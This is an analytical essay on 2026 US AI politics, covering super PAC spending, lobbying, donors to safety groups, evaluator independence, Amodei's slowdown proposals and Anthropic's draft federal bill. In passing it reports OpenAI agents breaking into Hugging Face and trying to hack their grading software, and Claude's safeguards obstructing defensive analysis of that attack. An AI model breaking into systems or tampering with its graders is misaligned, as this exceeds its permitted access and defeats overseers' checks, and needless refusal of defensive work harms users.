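Companies may gain less influence by supplying information to regulators than people expect, at least in public consultations. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments that companies, universities, campaigners and others sent to federal agencies about AI. Allowing for length, companies' comments cited fewer sources than other people's, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical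 evidence, their comments should have cited more sources. The paper found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. The study can't show what companies say in private meetings, or whether a comment with few citations was the one that persuaded an agency.

Companies can also use safety claims to argue against regulation. According to Tran and colleagues, Yew and Judge (2025) found that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight toward voluntary standards that favour AI companies. If a company can point to its own safety tests, a legislator may decide that a law is unnecessary.

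Opponents of SB 1047 made this argument. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), business groups said that they supported safe AI and that many of their members had signed voluntary commitments at the White House. OpenAI's letter also cited such commitments. Anthropic replied in its own letter that some companies had no safety plans and that nothing prevented those with plans from misleading the public about whether they followed them.

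Yew and Judge's argument also applies to SB 53, because companies still write their own safety plans. But California can now fine a large developer for breaking its plan or lying about it. Whether the law amounts to regulation or supervised self-regulation depends on how firmly the state enforces it.

Industry groups did not always invoke safety. After the Assembly passed SB 1047, the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose funders include Google and Amazon, said legislators were passing laws based on "science fiction fantasies". If large technology companies were spreading fear of AI to get regulation, a group they fund would have no reason to mock that fear when the regulation was about to pass.

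### The fight over preemption

Preemption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. It became a major issue because states were regulating AI and Congress mostly was not. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report in *Regulating AI* that states had enacted one AI-related law by 2016 and more than 131 by 2024.

In 2025 the Trump administration backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, with a threat to withhold federal money from states that defied it. Amodei publicly opposed it and asked for a federal transparency law instead. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

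In December 2025 President Trump tried another route, signing an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. The order couldn't override any state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so it also called for Sacks and another adviser to propose a federal law that would override state rules, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. The White House published its recommendations in March 2026.

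New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which required safety plans like California's but allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. SB 53 allows a state agency to accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule, and it stops California's cities and counties from adding their own rules for frontier models.

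Preemption would save companies money, but its effect on the public depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. Replacing 50 state laws with one equally strict national law would keep people's protection the same, while blocking them without a replacement would remove that protection and save companies even more. Companies that say they want federal regulation may have either in mind. Anthropic has at least drafted its own bill, which leaked in 2026.

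This fight also fits the barrier claim poorly. Large companies can afford to comply with a patchwork of state laws more easily than small ones can, so a company that wanted to weaken its smaller rivals might welcome the patchwork. But OpenAI, the main trade groups and Andreessen Horowitz have all argued for national rules, and Anthropic would also prefer them. They disagree about whether states should be free to regulate until Congress acts, and both sides have since put money into election campaigns.

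## Who funds AI campaigns and AI safety groups

The argument over whether states may regulate AI carried over into the 2026 congressional elections. Much of the money came through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites the writer Molly White's count that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Most of it came from two networks with opposing goals, both funded by people in the AI industry.

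### Leading the Future

Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a promised $100 million. It wants light regulation and federal preemption of state laws. Its lead committee passes money to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans.

Four people gave 93% of the $80.8 million that the Leading the Future network's committees had reported raising, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each.

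The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (NOTUS, 2026), but its lead committee's filing with the federal election regulator shows receipts of $50.3 million (FEC, 2026). The $125 million included affiliated committees and non-profits, and may have included pledges. A large announced total is useful to such a group even if the money never arrives, because a legislator who fears a $10 million campaign may avoid provoking one. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traces this approach to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily against its opponents in 2024.

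### Public First and Anthropic's $40 million

Public First wants stronger AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, founded it in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic gave its central non-profit, Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group says it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June. Counting the July gift, Anthropic has therefore supplied at most about 40% of the total. Public First Action doesn't have to name its other donors.

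Anthropic (2026) says that neither gift can be used to influence the election of any candidate. This condition may change very little. Suppose the non-profit wants to spend $20 million on public education and $20 million on elections, and its other donors have given $20 million. Without Anthropic's money, it can afford only one. If Anthropic gives $20 million for education, the non-profit can spend all of the other donors' money on elections. The condition has an effect only if Anthropic gives more than the non-profit would have spent on education anyway.

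Public First Action, a non-profit, paid for most of the network's campaigning. The two super PACs that support its preferred Democrats and Republicans had raised $29.2 million by the end of September, about 80% of it from Public First Action, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Anthropic's staff also gave about $3.2 million directly to the network's super PACs, by Citation Needed's count in *Public First*. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of that, and Public First can spend his donation on candidates, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

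### The race against Alex Bores

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York assembly member who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the two spent $21.3 million on his race, or 42% of everything they spent on primaries.

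Bores lost, even though his side of the AI fight had spent nearly twice as much as the other side. Leading the Future kept him out, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and may also advocate regulation.

The victory had other drawbacks. Public First Action raised $20 million in the ten days around the vote, and its organisers attributed the surge to anger at the pro-AI super PACs. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who had given $500,000, said he wouldn't donate again.

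### The November results

Both networks claimed success in November. Leading the Future had backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 of them had won, with two races still uncalled, when NDTV Profit published its count. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's AI safety bills. Public First had sent $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

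The higher success rate doesn't show that Leading the Future's money was more effective, because the network spent much of it on candidates who were going to win anyway. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, which two of its committees used to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won.

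Graham's defeat doesn't clearly show what voters think of AI either. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes a national swing to the Democrats that reached several Republican strongholds. Ballot measures on data centres are better evidence of public opinion on AI. According to Stan, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures that day, though someone may oppose a data centre because of its noise or electricity use without fearing extinction.

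Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. But the network wants to stop strict laws, which usually takes only 41 senators because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Public First has the harder task of getting a law passed.

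### Meta's committees and the size of each side

Meta has concentrated on state politics. It put $65 million into two super PACs to oppose state AI bills it considers burdensome, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). The American Technology Excellence Project received $45 million, and a super PAC that works only in California received $20 million. According to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, neither had begun spending by late June, although two smaller Meta committees had spent $1.9 million in Texas and Illinois.

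| Network | Raised | Spent directly on congressional races | Total election spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $80.8 million in filings | $37.3 million | At least $54 million |
| Public First | Over $80 million by June, by its own account | About $26.4 million | $63 million, by its own account |
| Meta's committees | At least $65 million | – | $1.9 million by late June |

The last two columns differ partly because the totals include state races and transfers to other groups. Much of the rest of Public First's spending presumably went through its non-profit.

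The two networks spent roughly the same amount on the federal elections, though the one asking for more regulation may have spent more. Meta's money gives opponents of regulation a large advantage in the states, if Meta spends it. Elon Musk spent far more on the elections than either network, over $445 million, but much of that had nothing to do with AI policy.

### Federal lobbying

Companies also pay lobbyists to influence Congress and federal agencies directly. The table combines figures from *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (Infobae, 2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (UA.News, 2026) and *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* (Digi.no).

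| Company | July to September 2026 | First nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | – |
| Apple | $3.1 million | – |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | $6.04 million |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | $5.64 million |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | $3.75 million |

Google spent about $6.5 million on lobbying in the first half of the year and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly their usual amounts. Spending by the newer companies is growing fastest. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61% more in the third quarter than a year earlier. POGO puts their combined spending for the quarter at $7.5 million, but the three figures in the table add up to only $5.8 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the total should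 still equal the sum of the three figures.

These amounts are tiny for the companies. Anthropic's nine months of lobbying cost it a little over an hour's revenue.

Some of the election money, and probably some of the lobbying money, supports AI regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic says it wants binding rules and has spent more on lobbying this year than OpenAI. But lobbying reports list only the subjects a company raised, not what it asked for. For example, Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls, but Anthropic wants to tighten them, while Nvidia sells the chips they restrict.

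### Whether the campaign money supports the barrier claim

OpenAI's president and one of its investors paid to defeat a politician whom Anthropic's chief executive and staff paid to elect. We would expect them to fund the same side if AI companies shared an interest in frightening people into regulation.

The barrier claim could still be true of Anthropic alone. In its July statement, Anthropic called for rules requiring developers of potentially catastrophic models to test them, let outsiders evaluate them and protect them from theft. The government could also slow or block a model that posed a serious risk. These rules would bind Anthropic, whose models are among the most capable. Anthropic also called for tighter controls on chip exports and action against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Those measures would mainly hurt Chinese developers, whose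 cheap models limit what Anthropic can charge. They fit the barrier claim much better, although Anthropic defends them as a way to keep advanced AI from authoritarian governments, not as a way to prevent extinction.

We can infer very little about Anthropic's sincerity from the size of its gifts. Forty million dollars is about 0.004% of the company's $1.1 trillion value at the offer price, so a favourable rule that raised this value by only 0.01% would repay the gifts. But a company that sincerely feared catastrophe could afford them just as easily.

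Andreessen and Horowitz have at least as clear an interest. Their firm has many AI investments, including a stake in OpenAI, according to NDTV's *AI Firm Anthropic Donates $20 Million To Support AI Regulation Lobbying*.

### Who pays for safety groups

Groups that study or warn about AI risk depend on a small number of rich donors, and several of the most important donors have owned part of an AI company.

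| Funder | Stake in AI companies | Examples of what the funder has paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype | Led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and was an early investor in DeepMind | Forecasting and advocacy groups |
| Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025 | Its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, invested in the same Anthropic round | Technical research, training and policy fellowships |
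| Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange | Put $500 million into Anthropic; its bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024 | Safety research, until FTX collapsed in 2022 |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum | His fortune comes from cryptocurrency | The Future of Life Institute |

Coefficient Giving has been the largest of these funders for most of the field's history. In 2025 it invited applications for about $40 million in grants for technical safety research. It has also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose fellows work on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Such fellowships bring expertise that Congress lacks, but a donor with an interest in AI is helping to pay for that advice on AI law. Moskovitz has reportedly moved his Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle. If so, a rise in Anthropic's value would give him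 more to donate but would not make him richer.

The Daily Wire cites Tallinn's grants in an article about Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. It quotes Parker Thayer, a researcher who noticed that officers of three safety groups had reposted Coxon's warning within 15 minutes. By Thayer's account, Tallinn had granted over $2.5 million to one of the groups, the AI Futures Project, $516,000 to another, Encode AI, and $2 million to an affiliate of the third, the AI Policy Network. The Daily Wire concludes that Coxon coordinated his announcement with people who had a financial stake in Anthropic. Coxon denies coordinating it with anyone.

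A shared donor is weak evidence of a plot in a field with so few donors. If Tallinn funded half of all AI safety groups, there would be a one in eight chance that three groups picked at random were all his grantees. These three weren't picked at random, since people who work on AI risk are the most likely to notice such a resignation and repost it quickly. Even if the groups knew about the resignation in advance, that wouldn't show that Anthropic's investors wanted it.

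### What a donor with AI shares stands to gain

Whether a donor would profit from a safety campaign depends on the policy it promotes. Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of Anthropic stock. A moratorium that cut the value of every AI company by 20% would cost the donor $200 million. A ban on open-weight models might let Anthropic charge more, and if that raised the company's value by 5%, the donor would gain $50 million.

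Coxon's message looks more like the first case. He criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic and said a temporary ban on improving AI might be necessary. He did so two months before Anthropic's stock market listing, when its investors had most reason to want calm. If the publicity had cut Anthropic's value by 1%, the imaginary donor would have lost $10 million, about twice the value of the three grants.

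Some calls to slow AI development would cost an Anthropic investor less than others. Tallinn signed the March 2023 open letter asking companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause would have applied to Anthropic, but Anthropic was behind OpenAI at the time and could have used the months to catch up.

A subtler danger is that grantees will go easy on the company their donor owns. A group could sincerely campaign for strict rules and still criticise OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic for the same conduct. Donations can have this effect without anyone giving instructions if staff worry about next year's grant. Comparing how the groups respond to similar incidents at the two companies would test this better than tracing reposts.

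Anthropic's wealth may soon matter much more to AI safety groups. If its seven founders gave these groups 1% of the roughly $111 billion they have pledged to charity, the groups would receive $1.1 billion, about nine times what Leading the Future and Public First spent on the 2026 elections. Groups that depended on that money would find it harder to criticise Anthropic and to persuade others that they were independent of it.

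### METR and the evaluators

Evaluators are in a more delicate position than campaigners because governments and the public may have to rely on their word. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questions METR's independence. It says that METR claims to take no money from AI companies but gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister.

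Karnofsky's job and marriage are well known. The claim about funding is harder to assess because the article gives no amount or date, and a small grant from years ago would matter much less than one covering half of this year's budget. The article also leaves out that Karnofsky had left Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic, so he no longer decides who gets its grants. If METR depends on this money, Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic is a more direct conflict of interest than Karnofsky's marriage, and the article doesn't mention that investment.

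If the claim about funding is true, METR might be lenient toward Anthropic or harsh toward its rivals, and here it was investigating a rival, OpenAI. But OpenAI itself acknowledged the break-in, so readers don't have to trust METR to believe that it happened. METR's judgement would matter more on questions that outsiders can't check, such as how likely the agents were to do it again.

The same article says that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture a far larger sum, $1 billion over five years, to act as an evaluator. If that is right, Accenture will receive about $200 million a year from the company whose safety it assesses. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly paid credit-rating agencies to rate the mortgage securities they sold, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. An evaluator that depends on one client for so much money has a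 stronger reason to please that client than METR would have because of a grant from a third party.

### What disclosure rules hide

Voters can see who gave to a super PAC, but the donor is often another organisation. Public First Action and Leading the Future's non-profit, Build American AI, don't have to reveal their funders. Trade associations can also keep their funders secret. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (2026) cites the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include Meta, Microsoft and IBM, as an example, and concludes that corporate spending on the elections is certainly higher than reported.

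Committees can also appear too late for voters to learn who funds them. Campaign Legal Center's *“Pop-up” Super PACs Game the System to Leave Voters in the Dark* describes groups that form shortly before an election and time their spending to delay disclosure. Building the Future, the newest part of Leading the Future's network, began advertising in mid-October and spent $2.5 million on Graham's race. Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026) reports that the group's accounts up to 30 September show no donations.

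Money can also be hard to trace as it passes through a committee. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Sledge's analysis as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

The rules require even less disclosure about donors to safety groups. A charity can publish every grant it receives without saying which shares its donors own. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't provide all of this information, because American rules require a company to name only its directors, its top executives and anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of its voting shares. An early investor with a 1% stake, worth $11 billion at the offer price, could fund a dozen safety groups without having to disclose the shares publicly.

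## The 2026 call by AI company leaders to slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the whole AI industry slow down. Doing so could cost Anthropic far more than its $40 million in political donations, which was a very small sum for the company.

### From a resignation to two essays

The argument had become urgent four days earlier, on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* (2026).

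Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because employees have to stay six months before they own any. He may still own OpenAI shares, but they would probably lose value if governments took his advice and temporarily banned improvements to AI. His inside knowledge counts for less than it might seem to, because he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He feared what the race would do to the company later, which outsiders can judge nearly as well.

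His account of private conversations is more useful. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express fear in private. If he is right, that counts against the claim that the warnings are a sales tactic, because people exaggerating to sell a product would sound more alarmed in public than in private. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, publicly agreed with Coxon. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that an AI far more capable than people pursues the goals its makers intend. Both men said that today's models could not cause extinction.

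On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Two things had changed his mind. AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. In July, OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face and then tried to hack the software that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

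Sam Altman agreed and promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out.

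President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

Trump did, however, invite technology executives to the White House on 29 September to sign an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". Six signed it: Amodei, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, companies are expected to do four things:

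- monitor their models for dangerous abilities and behaviour
- have an internal team check that the monitoring works
- bring in an outside auditor
- put an independent committee of the board in charge of oversight

None of this limits how fast anyone develops AI. The accord also specifies no testing method or common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Zuckerberg and Huang both signed it after dismissing fears of an AI takeover, which suggests that it requires little of them.

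On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He outlined a federal law and announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later.

### What they proposed and whom it binds

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside an AI company with almost the same access as its employees. They report incidents and check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Embedding these evaluators was the only part of the September plan that Anthropic promised to carry out alone.

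Amodei also wanted a limited exemption from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. If two AI companies agreed to delay their next models, they could face lawsuits even if their only motive was safety. The American Conservative quotes Amodei as asking for a "narrow waiver" covering "certain kinds of safety conversations".

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Suppose a company finishes a new model on 1 March. With a 60-day wait, its researchers could not use that model to make the next one more capable until 30 April. Until then they would have to use an older model for that work, though they could use the new one for safety research. Amodei wants a law that sets this wait at 60 to 90 days and lets a regulator extend it. For now Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment.

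Amodei also wants the authorities to be able to block a model that passes a certain level of ability if its safety hasn't improved to match. He didn't propose specific levels, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and Brockman propose limiting how far superintelligence may exceed people's abilities. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. OpenAI would track progress partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The proposal also gives governments no specific role, which is unsurprising because Brockman is a major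 donor to Leading the Future.

| Measure | Whom it binds now | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own promises |
| Controls and audits in the White House accord | The six signatories | "Morally", in Trump's word |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | An experiment it can end |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Nobody | Needs a law |
| Antitrust waiver | Nobody | Needs government action |
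| Limits on superintelligence | Nobody | Needs agreement among the companies |

### Who would pay the evaluators

Dave Karpf, who often analyzes technology executives' manifestos, opposes the plan, although he thinks Amodei is sincere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that an industry's own monitors do not work unless a government backs them. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and the fines are large.

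Karpf then asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic, and so has a reason not to offend the company. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from people who have invested in Anthropic. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

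This is a serious objection, and a public body could address it by collecting a fee from every frontier company and choosing the evaluators itself. Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. In the September essay, Amodei called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to slow down. He proposed voluntary standards alongside it because laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

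Karpf also says that Amodei supports only rules that favour Anthropic by requiring rivals to do what it already does. That criticism fits embedded evaluators well, but not the waiting period Amodei proposed two months later, which is more than four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted.

There is a little evidence on how the evaluators behave. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. So METR can publish what it finds. But this finding supports Amodei's case for slowing down and makes Claude look impressive, so it doesn't show what would happen if METR found something Anthropic wanted to hide.

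### Whether slowing down would create a cartel

David Sacks's 2025 accusation against Anthropic was mainly about state laws. The American Conservative makes a broader economic case against pacing, arguing that it would let the leading companies compete less hard.

Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on training to keep up with the other. If one cuts its spending to $6 billion, it saves $4 billion but falls behind and loses $8 billion in sales. If both cut, each saves $4 billion and neither loses customers to the other. Both would like to slow down, but each needs to know that the other will too. An antitrust waiver would let them agree to this, and embedded evaluators would catch anyone who cheated. The American Conservative compares this to the old railway cartels, which lobbied for published rates so that no member could secretly undercut the rest.

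Limiting the rules to the largest companies doesn't fully answer the objection. In the 1930s the president of General Electric, Gerard Swope, promoted a plan for government-backed cartels that exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees. The magazine also suspects that the real target is open-source models, and thinks a deal with China would restrain the cheap Chinese ones. These models can be useful for defence. Hugging Face used one, GLM, to analyse the attack on its systems because Claude's safeguards interfered with the work.

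The argument about spending is sound, but it doesn't reveal anyone's motive. If losing $8 billion in sales stops a greedy company from slowing down alone, it will also stop one that fears AI but needs the revenue to survive, so both would ask for coordination. Amodei presents coordination as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

The danger to customers depends on what the waiver covers. Companies would find it hard to use the waiver to raise prices if it only let them share findings about how models evade monitoring. But if it let them agree on release dates, two leading companies could each hold back a better model for six months while customers kept paying for the old one. A regulator could reduce the risk by attending the talks, publishing any agreement and banning discussion of prices. Without such conditions, most of the magazine's suspicion would be justified.

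A mandatory wait would also bind whoever has the most capable models, and competitors further back could use the time to catch up. A company trying to shut out rivals should dislike that. Anthropic also wants chip export controls and action against distillation, which would have the opposite effect because they would mainly hold back Chinese rivals.

### Critics who want much more

Other critics complain that the plan would hardly slow anything. In September the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing the car to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says 85 would have been more accurate. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude remain before AI becomes overwhelmingly capable,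 in which case six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks at most.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, that a 14-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day one by 126. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with each new model, but it is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and by this estimate his proposal would gain about four months.

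Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Eight states that are suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop the company from testing more advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026).

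These demands go much further than anything the companies have asked for, and most of the people making them don't sell AI. That is hard to explain if the fear of superintelligence comes only from the industry. The demands also make the companies' own proposals look convenient, since the companies could keep building AI under all of them.

Amodei's reason for carrying on is what he calls a race to the top. If a careful company leads the industry, he argues, rivals will copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that its safety standards are far too low to make up for this. Amodei's theory may be correct, but a company should be wary of any theory in which its own success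 makes the world safer.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic first disclosed the training delay to investors, in a prospectus filed on 26 October. The company had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its models against theft, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026). The disclosure appeared among the risk factors, which list what could hurt shareholders. Anthropic also warned there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Five weeks later, Amodei presented the same delay to the public as a way to hold Anthropic "to a higher standard of safety".

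The two accounts are compatible, since a delay can make AI safer and also cost money. The frightening language in the prospectus is not good evidence of fear, because companies list every risk they can think of, partly because shareholders can sue over one they left out. The same legal danger makes it likely that the delay was real. The delay also complicates Mowshowitz's view that the prospectus rules out slowing down alone, because Anthropic had already delayed at least one training run without waiting for its rivals.

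Other parts of the message to investors are harder to reconcile with a long slowdown. Karpf notes that Anthropic was boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. It also owes its suppliers an average of about $1.4 billion a week over the year from September 2026, whether or not it trains a new model. It could therefore survive a six-week pause much more easily than a two-year one.

### What Anthropic asked Congress for

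On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices, and Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), which relays Politico's account, agrees on the main points with Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), which examines the text more closely.

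The draft would require developers of the most powerful models to test them, publish findings and submit to independent evaluation. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

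Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. Hashim reports that the judge would give no special weight to the opinions of the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from not issuing one. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

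The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but they could certify themselves and the companies could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Karpf's complaint about paid monitors therefore applies even more to this draft than to the essay he criticised.

The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. In June Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July, because under the draft the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. If the risks changed, only Congress could strengthen the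 rules.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. He said the draft put a framework from June into legal language, and that some newer ideas, such as pacing, were not ready to include. He said Anthropic would rewrite the section on state laws and was considering stricter incident reporting and ways to stop companies from seeking out lenient evaluators. He defended the court's role as a guard against abuse.

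Cimino also said, correctly, that the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion came from existing California law. But that law, SB 53, uses them to define the risks a company must assess and disclose, while Anthropic's draft uses them to define when the government may stop a model. Setting the thresholds too high matters more in the draft because it would limit the government's power to act.

Some of the criticism of the bill went too far. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) concluded that the government could not regulate a model that might kill only a few people. The government could not block such a model under this bill, but the developer would still face testing requirements and lawsuits. Mowshowitz complained that an incident like the Hugging Face break-in would not trigger anything, but Cimino says the draft requires companies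 to report when a model escapes and gets into outside systems.

By late November Amodei was asking for something much stronger. The table's description of the second essay's proposals draws partly on Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

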